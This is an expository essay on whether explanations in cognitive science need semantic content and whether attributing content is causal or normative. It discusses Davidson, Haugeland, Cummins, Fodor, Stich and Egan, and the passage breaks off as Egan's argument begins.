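# Semantic content in cognitive explanation: whether it is needed, and whether attributing it is causal or normative

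## What does it mean to explain behaviour by what a system represents?

People ordinarily explain what someone does by citing what that person believes and wants. A woman takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. This explanation identifies her belief by its semantic content, meaning what it represents about the world (that it will rain). Cognitive scientists extend this pattern to processes inside people. They explain how someone recognises a face or reaches for a cup by supposing that internal states represent faces and positions, and that the brain transforms those states in ways that suit what they represent. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what the content contributes to such explanations.

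Part of the argument is about whether we need to mention what a system represents to explain its behaviour. A neuroscientist could in principle trace the nerve impulses from the sound of the forecast to the movement of the woman's arm towards the umbrella without mentioning rain. Perhaps "she believes that it will rain" is only a handy label for a stretch of that process. Or perhaps the nerve-by-nerve account misses something, since she would also have taken the umbrella after reading the forecast or seeing the clouds, and those routes into her brain have little in common apart from the information that it will rain.

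When we say she acted because of her belief, we seem to name a cause of what she did, and we also show that it was sensible. Brewer (1995), in *Mental causation*, takes for granted that in a good explanation of this kind the action depends causally on the belief, and the belief makes the action intelligible as rational in the light of the person's other attitudes and circumstances. But *Reasons, actions, and the will* describes a consensus, still strong in the early 1960s, that reasons could not be causes of anything, so that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

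The philosopher Donald Davidson broke that consensus in 1963. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004) quotes his point that someone may have a good reason to do something, and do it, but be moved by something else. Suppose the woman expects rain and has also promised to return the umbrella to a colleague. Either is a good reason to take it. If only the promise moved her, the belief about rain justifies taking the umbrella but doesn't explain why she took it. Davidson saw no real alternative to a causal account of this difference. On his view, the reason that explains an action is the pair of belief and "pro-attitude" (a desire, or something like one) that caused it.

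That shows at most that the belief is a cause, and leaves open whether it causes the action because of its content. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* illustrates the stronger claim with a belief that the water in a bucket is frozen. The belief leads someone to put the bucket over a fire, and does so because its content is that the water is frozen rather than steaming hot. A sceptic can accept that the belief caused the action but reply that it did so only because of its neural properties.

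Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain can act reasonably even if the sky stays clear and no rain counted in favour of taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) therefore separates normative reasons, the facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acts. Davidson took motivating reasons to be mental states. Most philosophers now disagree, because a person deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks about the weather and hardly ever about her own beliefs. On their view, her reason is what she believes, namely that it will rain. It is not obvious how something of that kind could cause her arm to move.

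### Representations, vehicles and contents

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses "content" for what a representation represents and "vehicle" for what carries that content. On a printed page, the ink is the vehicle and the sentence's meaning is the content. In the brain, the vehicle might be a single neuron or the activity of a population of neurons, and a scientist can identify it without deciding what, if anything, it means.

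A state with content has a standard of correctness. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, calls this a satisfaction condition, the condition under which the state represents things accurately. Misrepresentation occurs when the state is present but the condition fails, as when a scrub jay looks for its hidden food in the wrong place. Any account of content has to leave room for such errors, which is difficult. Martínez considers a toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall and a white wall under a concealed red lamp can cause the same state in a viewer. On this theory, the state means "red, or white under a red lamp", so a viewer fooled by the lamp has not misrepresented the wall.

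Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes that a person takes towards a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* includes the example "Pia hopes that it will rain". Pia's hope has the same content as the commuter's belief, but the difference in attitude affects what each of them will do.

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", a technical term that has nothing special to do with intending. Unlike sitting next to something, believing in something does not require that it exist, as past belief in Poseidon shows. The way a person picks out the object also matters. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, imagine that Jones is the Mad Strangler. Anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, however they think of him. But someone who hopes that Jones will marry his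 sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. What he does about the wedding will match how he represents Jones, and a complete description of Jones himself would not predict it.

### Behaviourism and its three complaints

For much of the twentieth century, the leading programme in psychology tried to explain behaviour without appealing to what a system represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes a rule of method (psychology should study behaviour, not inner states), a research programme (explain behaviour by stimuli, responses and histories of reward) and a thesis about meaning (saying that someone believes it will rain is just saying how she tends to behave). B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist, combined all three.

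Skinner objected to explaining behaviour by inner states because "they are not relevant in a functional analysis", though he did not deny that they exist. He pictured a chain with three links, running from the environment through the nervous system to behaviour. If the environment lawfully determines the middle link and the middle link lawfully determines behaviour, then a law connects the environment to behaviour directly. Knowledge of the middle link may clarify that law but cannot change it, so on his view psychology can relate behaviour to the environment without describing what happens in between.

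Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1957 that the thesis about meaning was circular. Believing that it will rain goes with taking an umbrella only in people who want to stay dry, and "want" is another mental word. The research programme had trouble explaining language. Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that no history of reward seems to account for the ability of children of four or five to produce and understand sentences they have never heard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the deepest difficulty was that behaviour appears to depend on how the individual represents the environment. Years of reward for pointing at ice cream won't make someone point at it if she does not see it as ice cream.

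Cognitivism, the rival view, explains intelligent behaviour by internal processes that operate on representations. In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, Haugeland (1978) includes a bracketed "only" in his definition, which allows a stronger version in which nothing else could explain intelligent behaviour. That version is doubtful for some skills. A fielder can catch a ball by computing where it will land or, as Martínez notes, by running so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity. Representation plays no meaningful part in the second account.

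Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is a kind of reckoning. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) asks why the idea took three centuries to catch on and attributes the delay to three old difficulties.

The oldest problem is how thoughts could cause behaviour at all. If thoughts belong to an immaterial mind, as Descartes held, they seem unable to move a body, because physics explains the motions of bodies entirely by their interactions with other bodies.

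Explaining behaviour by what a system represents also raises the problem of the homunculus, the little person in the head. Thinking follows rules of reason, though sometimes badly, and whether a rule applies to a thought depends on what the thought means. It therefore seems that something in the system must understand the thoughts to apply the rules. Since understanding them is itself thinking, the explanation assumes the ability it was meant to explain.

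The last difficulty, and the one that most troubled behaviourists, is that invoking beliefs and desires is too easy. The woman with the umbrella might instead expect a dry day and want to look prudent. If no independent check could favour one explanation over another, mental explanations are not testable. Haugeland adds that the behaviourists' alternative was "just too hard", since they could scarcely describe the regularities in real behaviour without mental terms, let alone explain them.

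A chess-playing computer seems to escape all three. Nobody thinks it has a soul, or that its decisions break the laws of physics when they produce a move on a screen. It follows the rules of chess and rules of thumb for choosing good moves, and there is no small player inside it. There also seems to be a fact about which reasoning it went through on any given occasion. Haugeland concedes that this argument is "a bit swift". The analogy helps only if a machine can respect meanings without understanding them.

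### How a mechanism can respect meaning without consulting it

In Haugeland's account, a formal system is a game of moving tokens according to rules. It is defined by its tokens, starting position and legal moves. His example is peg solitaire, which starts with thirty-two pegs filling every hole but the centre one on a cross-shaped board. A player jumps one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and removes the neighbour, aiming to finish with a single peg in the centre. Nothing outside the board affects which moves are legal. Every peg is definitely either in a hole or not, and checking a move takes a finite number of steps.

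The material does not matter either. Haugeland describes a second game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each bearing a letter and a numeral. All the dominoes begin in the start basket except D4, which begins in the finish basket. A triad is three dominoes with the same letter and consecutive numerals, or the same numeral and consecutive letters. A player may move each domino of a triad to the opposite basket if one of the end dominoes is in the finish basket and the other two dominoes are in the start basket. This is peg solitaire again, though it looks like a different game. If the dominoes are laid out in a grid, with letters for rows and numerals for columns, a domino in the start basket is a peg in its hole, and switching D2, D3 and D4 at the outset is the jump from D2 over D3 into the empty centre.

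Algebra is also a formal system, but its tokens, unlike pegs, have meanings. One of its rules lets a person cancel a term added to both sides of an equation, so that *x* + 3 = 5 + 3 becomes *x* = 5. A machine can carry out this step by matching shapes, responding only to formal (or syntactic) properties, which a mechanism can detect without regard to what the tokens mean. Yet if the first equation is true, so is the second. The step is therefore also a semantic transformation, a change from one representation to another that makes sense given their contents. Because the rule guarantees in advance that form and meaning match, nobody has to consult the meaning when making the move. Haugeland's slogan is that if the syntax is right, "the semantics will take care of itself". His answer to the homunculus is a "semantic engine", Dennett's term for an automatic formal system with an interpretation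 under which its formal steps make sense.

Egan's example of an adding machine separates the layers more exactly. At the bottom are physical states *p*₁ and *p*₂, which cause a third, *p*₃. A realization function *f*ᴿ identifies these states as vehicles, here the numerals *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. An interpretation function *f*ᴵ assigns numbers to the numerals. The machine adds if the causal transitions line up with the arithmetic:

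*f*ᴵ(*s*₃) = *f*ᴵ(*s*₁) + *f*ᴵ(*s*₂)

When the machine is in the states that represent 2 and 3, it goes into the state that represents 5. Egan holds that a representation takes part in causal processes because of its vehicle. Others also require its content to be causally relevant to the part it plays in cognition. This is one of William Ramsey's conditions on a theory of representation, which Egan lists.

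Interpreting a system's symbols can still help an observer predict its behaviour. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs that look like gibberish, such as "84−1×5=". Of the more than a trillion ways to reassign the usual meanings among its fifteen symbols, nearly all yield falsehoods or nonsense, but one makes every string a true equation. Under that interpretation, "84−1×5=" means 8 − 4 = 3 + 1. Suppose the machine then prints "7401" and pauses. The shapes alone suggest no continuation, but under the same interpretation the fragment means "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol has to be the one that means three, which is "×". The observer has predicted the output from its meaning, although the machine produced it by processing the symbols according to their form. An engineer with the machine's full program could have made the same prediction without knowing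 any arithmetic.

### Original and derived intentionality

The adding machine's numerals, like maps and books, have derived intentionality. They are about things only through the beliefs and purposes of the people who make and use them. One might conclude that derived meaning must ultimately come from something whose meaning is original, or underived, and that human thoughts are this source.

In Dennett and Haugeland's example of a vending machine, the purposes of the people who install the machine, rather than anything inside it, determine which coin its internal state is about. When someone inserts an American quarter, the machine enters a certain state, Q, and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless slug also puts it into Q, which its owners call a mistake. Suppose the machine is then moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same stock as American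 quarters and standard vending machines cannot tell the two apart. The mechanism works as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting an American quarter is an error.

Few people would object to saying that there is no deeper fact about what a vending machine's internal states represent, but philosophers dispute whether the same is true of a person. Suppose Jones unknowingly travels to a planet populated by "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist with special apparatus could distinguish from horses, and looks at one. Believers in original intentionality, among whom Dennett and Haugeland count Jerry Fodor and John Searle, hold that there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly thinks he sees a horse or correctly thinks he sees a schmorse, however hard it is to discover. Dennett denies that there is such a fact. In his view, whatever stores a shopping list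 in the shopper's brain has only derived intentionality, just as a list written on paper does.

The denial raises the awkward question of who uses the brain's list as the shopper uses the paper one. Haugeland suggests that original intentionality must depend on an object's structure and dispositions in relation to its environment. A book does not respond to what is written in it, but a robot that acted on its opinions, defended them and gave them up when faced with contrary evidence would be much harder to treat as a mere carrier of other people's meanings.

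### Why need and cause are separate questions

The machine with the strange arithmetic is a reason to doubt that content is indispensable to explanation exactly when it is a cause. Numbers do not move the machine's parts, but nobody can explain why all its outputs are true, or even state that they are, without saying what its symbols mean. So a philosopher can hold that some explanations require content and also that content causes nothing.

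Conversely, content could be a cause of behaviour even though an explanation leaves it out, as Skinner's chain shows. Suppose the middle link is the woman's belief, and its content makes the difference to what she does. If the forecast determines her belief and the belief determines her action, a psychologist who knows the law connecting forecast to action can explain why she takes an umbrella without mentioning the belief.

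Treating the attribution of a belief as a judgement about what is reasonable also leaves open whether explanations need semantic content. A friend who wants to know what someone's umbrella was for needs to know about her belief about rain, but a scientist who wants only to predict how her arm moves might not.

People often link the two questions by assuming that a good explanation mentions only what plays a causal role. On that assumption, if the mechanism responds only to form, the theory can drop the content. But someone who thinks the theory should also explain why the machine's outputs are true can agree about the mechanism and still keep the content.

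## How does cognitive science assign content to internal states?

Physicists often explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature and starting conditions. They also explain laws by deriving them from other laws, as when they derive the law of the pendulum from Newton's laws of motion. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim turned this pattern into a general model of scientific explanation. The philosopher Robert Cummins notes in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that few people still defend the model, because it faces so many counterexamples. It also fits much of psychology badly. For example, an equation relating chess positions to moves would not explain how people manage to play chess.

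In a 1978 paper, Haugeland identifies three distinctive features of cognitivism. Cognitivists explain an ability by describing organised parts and how they interact, rather than mainly looking for quantitative laws. They interpret the states of those parts as meaningful. They also allow for reduction to a lower-level science, but of a kind that other sciences don't use.

The first feature is not unique to explanations of the mind. In a 1977 draft of his *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"*, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, agreed that equations are not the main way to describe mental processes and added that the same is true of digestion. A physiologist explains digestion by saying what the stomach and intestines each do, but does not say that a state of the stomach means something or could be mistaken.

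Knowing how the parts are organised also helps settle what a system is doing. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, compares two devices that both answer 28 when given 4 × 7. One adds four sevens, and the other looks up the answer in a table its maker filled in beforehand. Dietrich counts only the first as a multiplier, since its procedure can in principle handle any multiplication problem, while the maker of the second had to get the products from somewhere else. Infinitely many functions fit any finite list of inputs and outputs, so the list alone can't show that a device multiplies. Dietrich concedes, though, that if the two devices behaved identically and nobody could open them, we would be unable to resist saying that both multiply.

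A physicist reduces the law of the pendulum by deriving it from more basic laws. A cognitivist instead explains how a part does its job, such as listing the legal moves in a chess position, by showing how simpler parts do that job together. Eventually the jobs are so simple that an engineer or a biologist can say what physical process does them. This replaces the homunculus with a hierarchy of parts, each less intelligent than the whole it belongs to.

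### An adding machine with two mappings

Egan describes an adder using two functions, one from physical states to numerals and another from numerals to numbers. For example, a machine might have three rows of three wires, two rows for input and one for output, with each wire carrying either 0 or 5 volts. The first function maps 5 volts to the numeral "1" and 0 volts to the numeral "0". The second maps each row of numerals to a number in binary, where the three places stand for four, two and one.

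| | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state (volts) | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 5 | 5, 0, 5 |
| Numerals | 010 | 011 | 101 |
| Number | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The voltages on the input wires cause the voltages on the output wires. Under the two mappings, the same event is a step from 2 and 3 to their sum, which makes it a semantic transformation. One correct answer is weak evidence that the machine adds, since a machine with its output stuck at 5, 0, 5 volts would also get 2 + 3 right. This machine adds because its output maps to the correct sum for every pair of inputs whose sum fits on three wires.

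Changing either mapping changes what the machine does. If we read the numerals from right to left, the machine outputs 5 when given 2 and 6, which is not their sum. If we keep the usual reading order but take 0 volts as "1" and 5 volts as "0", it outputs 2 when given 5 and 4. Under this scheme, its output is always 7 less than the sum of its inputs.

Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, built a theory of representation on cases like this one. He starts from the puzzle that addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any machine. His solution, in the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, is to distinguish satisfying a function from instantiating one. An adding machine satisfies a function *g* that takes button presses to displays. It instantiates addition because there is an interpretation *I* under which *g* lines up with addition:

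*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*)

Cummins compares the explanation of how a calculator adds to Tower Bridge in London. The lower span is the causal process from buttons to display, and the upper span is the step from two numbers to their sum. Interpretation connects the spans at each end, linking the button presses to the two numbers and the display to their sum.

On this theory, there is no further fact about what the machine's states represent. Suppose the factory mislabelled the buttons and crossed the display's wires. A display that looks like "5" would still mean five to us, but in the machine it might mean something else, and we would find out what by looking for an interpretation under which the machine adds. An archaeologist who dug up an ancient adding machine would have to do the same before she could use it.

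Cummins accepts that, in a sense, the machine adds because it represents numbers, but he thinks it more important that it represents numbers because it adds. If he is right, it is hard to see how the content of the numerals could make the machine add, since they have that content only because the machine adds. But we still need the content to say what the machine is doing, as with Haugeland's arithmetic machine.

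He calls this kind of representation "s-representation" ("s" for simulation) and finds it in ordinary mathematical modelling too. Galileo used the areas of a rectangle and a triangle to represent the distances covered by a body at constant speed and by a uniformly accelerating one. Galileo could stipulate what the figures stood for, but the stipulation worked only because their geometry tracked the bodies' motion.

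Programmers often discover that they have not represented what they meant to. Someone writing a program to play bridge may say that a data structure represents the opponent's hand. If the program fails completely, Cummins thinks the structure does not represent the hand, whatever the programmer labeled it. The fault may lie in the processes that use the structure, and fixing them could make it represent the hand without any change to the structure itself. Failure also comes in degrees, so Cummins counts misrepresenting something as a failure to represent it that is not too severe.

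### Which interpretations are legitimate?

With enough ingenuity, someone can map almost anything onto almost anything else. If every one-to-one mapping counted as an interpretation, an adding machine would also be a multiplying machine. But to multiply with it, a user would have to read the displayed "4" as four after entering 2 and 2, and as three after entering 1 and 3. She would be ignoring the display and doing the multiplication herself, which Cummins calls cheating.

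He considers requiring that the two functions be isomorphic, that is, share the same structure. This excludes multiplication, since no number behaves in addition as zero does in multiplication. But it allows the function that adds two numbers and multiplies the result by 2π. An ordinary adding machine does not compute that function, and anyone who reads its display that way has done the multiplication themselves.

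Cummins therefore wants only "direct" interpretations, in which the system does the work and the interpretation is relatively trivial. He admits that he cannot define directness. A user with a large enough look-up table could read products off the display without calculating anything, and a machine that adds in base 3 really does add, even if some of us find translating its display as hard as adding. He assumes that direct interpretation exists because the standard explanation of adding machines is correct and depends on it. That assumption is reasonable for adding machines, since hardly anyone doubts the explanation, but it is less persuasive for minds, since people disagree about whether the explanation is correct.

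Cummins finds that the way a larger system uses a state doesn't narrow down what the state's real content could be. Anything connected to the output wires of the three-wire adder will respond to their voltages, which are the same whether they mean the sum or the sum minus 7. Cummins's own example is a robot that picks up rubbish. It would do the job equally well whether its states represented the objects around it or numbers, provided that the two had the same structure.

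He responds by accepting that a state can have several contents, each relative to a function that the system simulates. An adding machine simulates other functions too, but this doesn't affect the explanation of how it adds. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, agrees that a mapping gives a straightforward sense in which a state carries information, but she also asks what part, if any, assigning content plays in explaining the mind.

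### Making sense beyond arithmetic

Haugeland had earlier tried to say what separates a real interpretation from an arbitrary one. He describes a machine that prints strange arithmetic, and one of the wrong schemes for reading it turns its first output into "9 ÷ 9 = 8". Haugeland thinks such a scheme is not an interpretation at all, because to interpret something is to make sense of it. An occasional false equation would be the machine's mistake, but if a scheme makes the outputs false at random, the scheme is wrong.

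For most systems, an interpretation must do more than make the outputs true. If you ask a machine for the capital of Illinois, "It is Chicago" is false but makes far more sense as a reply than an irrelevant truth of arithmetic. Haugeland also expects a system to draw obvious conclusions from what it already holds and to remove inconsistencies. Its states must also fit its surroundings. If a scheme assigns the meaning "Lo, a flaming giraffe" to the token that appears whenever a rabbit runs past, the scheme is probably wrong. Some speech acts have prerequisites too, so if we read a system's outputs as offers and they keep coming out as offers to sell people the planet Mars, that counts against our reading.

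Haugeland knows of no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and doubts that a precise definition is possible. He calls this one of the deepest problems in cognitive science. It bears directly on whether content is normative, because everything on his list is a standard that the system can meet or fail to meet. Similarly, Cummins holds that a system thinks about a domain, rather than merely reacting to its environment, only if what it does is warranted or rational given its inputs and internal states. Still, we may use a standard to discover what a state means without that standard giving the state its meaning.

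### Three places to bring in content

Haugeland points out that a single computer is many machines at once. It switches voltages at one level of description, manipulates ones and zeros at another, and plays chess at a third, and none of these is what it "really" is. So theorists can choose the level at which to bring in content.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, assigned content at the level of the program. In 1976 they proposed that being a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Such a system has symbols, which are physical patterns it can combine into expressions, and processes that create, copy, modify and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. For instance, a robot's expression designates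 a particular block if the robot can use the expression to find the block and pick it up. This requires more than a mapping from expressions to objects, because it ties content to what having the expression enables the system to do.

In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels and illustrated them with a cash register. The top level specifies what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits how we think prices ought to combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which the cashier rings up the goods should not affect the bill. The middle level specifies how the device represents the numbers and which procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, since a child with a pencil may add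 the same way the cash register does. On this reading, the top level introduces content, because the theory there is already about prices and sums, and the middle level describes the vehicles that carry that content. Egan and her critics disagree about whether Marr's theory of vision also needs contents such as edges, or only the mathematics.

Newell went further in 1982 and described a level that has contents but no vehicles. At this "knowledge level", a theorist attributes goals, possible actions and knowledge to an agent, and predicts that it will choose an action that it knows will lead to one of its goals. If the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry, and knows that it will rain and what umbrellas do, we can predict that she will take one without knowing how her brain stores that knowledge. The prediction depends entirely on her being rational. Newell acknowledged that such predictions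 are incomplete, since real agents often fail to use what they know, and explaining those failures requires describing the symbols they use.

### Skills and moods

Haugeland doubted that cognitivism could explain everything that matters to intelligence, because much skilled action does not seem to involve reasoning. His 1978 paper cites work on optical holography, which can locate a known pattern in a scene by passing light through a hologram, with no steps that look like inferences. If skills work in a similar way, the mechanism may have no internal states that a theorist could interpret as premises and conclusions.

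McCarthy's *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978) distinguishes two versions of cognitivism. Competence cognitivism holds that the output of a mental process follows from its inputs as a conclusion follows from its premises. Performance cognitivism adds that the mechanism carries out a deduction. If the brain produces some results faster than any deduction could, that is a problem only for performance cognitivism. A fielder who runs so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity ends up where a calculation would have sent him, so he fits competence cognitivism but not performance cognitivism.

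McCarthy accepted performance cognitivism for some mental phenomena and competence cognitivism for many more. The distinction answers the objection about speed, but competence cognitivism no longer explains behavior by internal processes that operate on representations. It shows that what the fielder does makes sense in light of what he sees, without implying that anything inside him represents the ball's landing place.

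McCarthy thought moods were the hardest of Haugeland's challenges. A melancholy person finds fewer long-term goals worth pursuing, but she does not seem to infer this from her melancholy. To make the problem as hard as possible, McCarthy imagined that the mood is simply a high concentration of a chemical, "melancholine", in the blood. The chemical might make some thoughts come to mind more often or more urgently, and suppress others. Or it might produce the thought "I am melancholy", which triggers learned habits. He also considered a rule that anyone who is melancholy should list things that might go wrong, but found it implausible.

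Any of these proposals has to explain how someone can reach opposite conclusions from consistent sets of beliefs. McCarthy's answer was that people jump to the conclusion that the things they have thought of are all the things there are. Suppose someone planning a trip thinks of two obstacles, sees how to get round both and decides the trip will go well. In a worse mood, she thinks of a third and decides it won't. She reasons in the same way both times, but from a longer list the second time. If the chemical works by changing which thoughts come to mind, however, part of the explanation of her conclusion is a cause with no content. McCarthy himself said his proposal assumes a partly "non-logical" system for retrieving information.

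Haugeland later used "cognitivism" for a stronger claim, that the rational intellect is all there is to the mind. In *Two Dogmas of Rationalism* he rejected this claim as a dogma that distorts the importance of love, integrity and commitment. Dietrich uses the word for the view that thinking consists of rational steps between propositions. He objects that the brain might perform other computations, such as operations on vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Theorists would still have to interpret the brain's states to say what it computed, but the interpretation might not include anything that could serve as a premise.

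### What do scientists mean by "representation"?

Cummins thinks it naive to assume that everyday psychology, computational theories, connectionism and neuroscience all use the same notion of representation, because they use representation to explain different things. In a classical computer program, the symbols that the program manipulates are the things that have meanings. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple connected units, often assign meanings to patterns of activity across many units, while the computation takes place in the individual units.

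Neuroscientists commonly assign content by looking for covariation. For example, they call a structure in a frog's visual system a motion detector because its activity rises and falls with movement in front of the frog. But covariation alone is a poor guide to content. The direction of a bee's dance represents where the flowers are, but it covaries just as well with the absence of a cloud of insecticide there. The philosopher Ruth Millikan suggested that the dance is about flowers because past dances that led other bees to flowers explain why bees still dance. Cummins objects that neither covariation nor history suits computational theories. These theories use representations to explain how a system comes to be in states that match the world, so he says they cannot define representation as that match. They also treat thinking as dependent on a system's present structure, regardless of its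 history.

In 2023 Luis Favela and Edouard Machery published a survey of how researchers use the word "representation". They gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers scenarios about how a brain responds to stimuli, and tested their willingness to describe the response using "representation" and five alternatives, including "about" and "carry information". Answers differed little between the three disciplines. Participants were uncertain which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and preferred causal descriptions that did not mention representation.

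Reactions to short scenarios are limited evidence about what a developed theory needs. A physicist might hesitate over a vignette about "force" and still use the concept precisely at work. But the survey does weaken one common argument for content, that scientists rely on representations and philosophers should defer to scientists. If scientists are unsure when the word "representation" applies, their use of it cannot show that their explanations need content. Favela and Machery considered both reforming the concept of representation and eliminating it.

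## Could a theory that never mentions content explain cognition?

If Haugeland is right about semantic engines, a thinking machine moves from one state to the next because of the form of its states, not their meaning. We could then predict everything the machine does from a complete list of the forms and the rules connecting them. Some philosophers conclude that a theory of the mind could consist of such a list. Others accept that the list would predict what the machine does but think the theory must also mention content.

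### The formality condition

Fodor distinguishes two views that cognitive psychologists tend to hold together. On the weaker view, believing that Marvin is melancholy means having one relation to an internal representation with that content, and hoping so means having a different relation to it. The stronger view adds that mental processes respond only to the formal properties of these representations. Fodor called this the formality condition in his 1980 paper *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*. He admitted that he could not define "formal" precisely, but roughly, an operation is formal if we can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Rotating a mental image counts as formal, although an image has no obvious syntax.

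Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that simulated moving blocks on request, reported where they were and discussed its plans in something like English. No blocks existed, but Winograd had arranged the machine's memory to hold the data it would have held if there had been blocks to see and move. Fodor described it as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Any beliefs we might credit to the program were false, but it ran exactly as it would have if they had been true.

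The condition excludes some ordinary mental states from psychology. Nobody can know what is false or see what isn't there, so whether someone knows or sees something depends on more than the form of her internal states. A psychologist who accepts the condition can study the commuter's belief that it will rain, but not her knowledge that it will. The psychologist will give the same explanation of why she takes her umbrella whether the forecast was right or wrong. Fodor accepted that her thoughts are about rain because of how she is related to the world, but he doubted that a science of such relations was feasible.

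### A psychology of pure syntax

In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that psychologists should stop classifying mental states by content. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation in classical computational theories*, sets out Stich's reasons. We attribute a belief to someone by imagining what we would say in a similar situation. Such judgements are vague, vary with context, and fail for people very unlike us, such as small children and some people with mental illness. Content also depends on a person's relations to her surroundings, so classifying by content can separate states that would cause the same behaviour.

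Stich illustrated a theory that never mentions content by explaining why Mary runs out of a burning building. She has a "D-state", the counterpart of a desire, with the form F ⊃ L, where "⊃" is a logician's "if … then". Inhaling smoke causes a "B-state", the counterpart of a belief, with the form I. She already has a B-state with the form I ⊃ N, and the two together cause another with the form N. Similar steps follow until she runs. We can read F as "the building is on fire", L as "I leave", I as "I am inhaling smoke" and N as "there is a fire nearby". These readings help us follow the explanation, but it would make the same predictions without them.

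Ned Block objected that if we should drop content because syntax gives a more detailed account of the causes, we should also drop syntax for chemistry, for the same reason. Ramsey answers that Stich wanted to classify the same symbols by their form instead of their meaning, not to move to a lower level. That answers Block's objection, but we still need to know which classification better explains what people do.

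Fodor thought a theory of cognition had to mention content. We often can't predict what someone will do without knowing how he represents the people involved, as in the case of Jones and the Mad Strangler. Fodor suggested that states with different contents always involve formally different representations, so classifying states by content roughly agrees with classifying them by form.

The agreement is only rough. When Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", their thoughts have the same form and tend to lead to the same behaviour, but one may be true and the other false. Fodor accepted both classifications, and counted Sam and Misha as being in the same state when explaining their behaviour.

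In 1987 Fodor said that Stich had missed a distinction between psychological laws and the mechanisms that implement them. For example, it is a law that tall parents tend to have tall children. The mechanism involves genes and can be described without mentioning height, but the law is still about height. Similarly, psychological laws can be about what people believe and want even if the mechanisms respond only to the form of mental representations. Formal mechanisms are therefore compatible with laws about content, but this does not show that such laws exist or that content causes anything.

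### What makes a symbol a representation?

Even if psychologists found good laws about content, they would still have to say what makes an internal state a representation. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. The position of a compass needle depends on magnetic north, and that dependence might determine what the needle is about. We can tell what kind of compass it is by whether someone has mounted it on a dashboard or holds it in the hand. But the needle serves as a representation only because someone uses it to find north. Similarly, a person could know what a quarter does in a Coke machine, and how it came to be worth 25 cents, without knowing that people trade it for goods, which is what makes it money.

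Ramsey thinks many accounts of computational psychology don't explain how the brain uses a symbol to stand for something. They describe the causal role that makes the symbol a belief rather than a desire, and perhaps a causal link to the world that gives it content. Without an explanation of how the brain uses the symbol, calling it a representation adds nothing to calling it an intermediate cause. Ramsey does believe that classical computational theories can provide this explanation, but only if we stop treating their symbols as scientific versions of everyday beliefs.

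### Marr's edge detector

Frances Egan argues from theories that scientists have proposed. Her main example is an early stage of visual processing in Marr's theory. That stage takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image and helps find where brightness changes sharply.

The filter first blurs the image, replacing the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it. This removes small random variations. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian, *G*, whose width is σ. The filter then applies an operation called the Laplacian, ∇², which measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing. Both steps combine into a single formula:

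∇²*G*(*x*, *y*) = [(*x*² + *y*² − 2σ²) / (2πσ⁶)] · exp[−(*x*² + *y*²) / (2σ²)]

Here *x* and *y* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the point the filter is working on. The output at that point is the sum of the surrounding brightness values, each multiplied by the formula's value at its position.

A row of six points is enough to show how this finds an edge. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the blurring and replaces the Laplacian with a second difference, which is the sum of the brightness of a point's two neighbours minus twice its own brightness. At position 3, for example, the second difference is 10 + 20 − 2 × 10 = 10.

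| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second difference | | 0 | +10 | −10 | 0 | |

The output changes sign between positions 3 and 4, which is where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing.

The six numbers in the calculation need not represent light. If they were the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, the same sign change would mark a sudden increase in volume. Egan thinks it plausible that each sense has a filter of this kind. She also points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved very differently, or in a brain kept alive in a vat. In some of those settings its output would not help in seeing or hearing anything, and a theorist might have no reason to assign it any content beyond the mathematics.

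### Egan's argument

Egan's target is the view, which she attributes to Fodor among others, that cognitive science explains behaviour by states that are essentially about things. Her argument has three premises:

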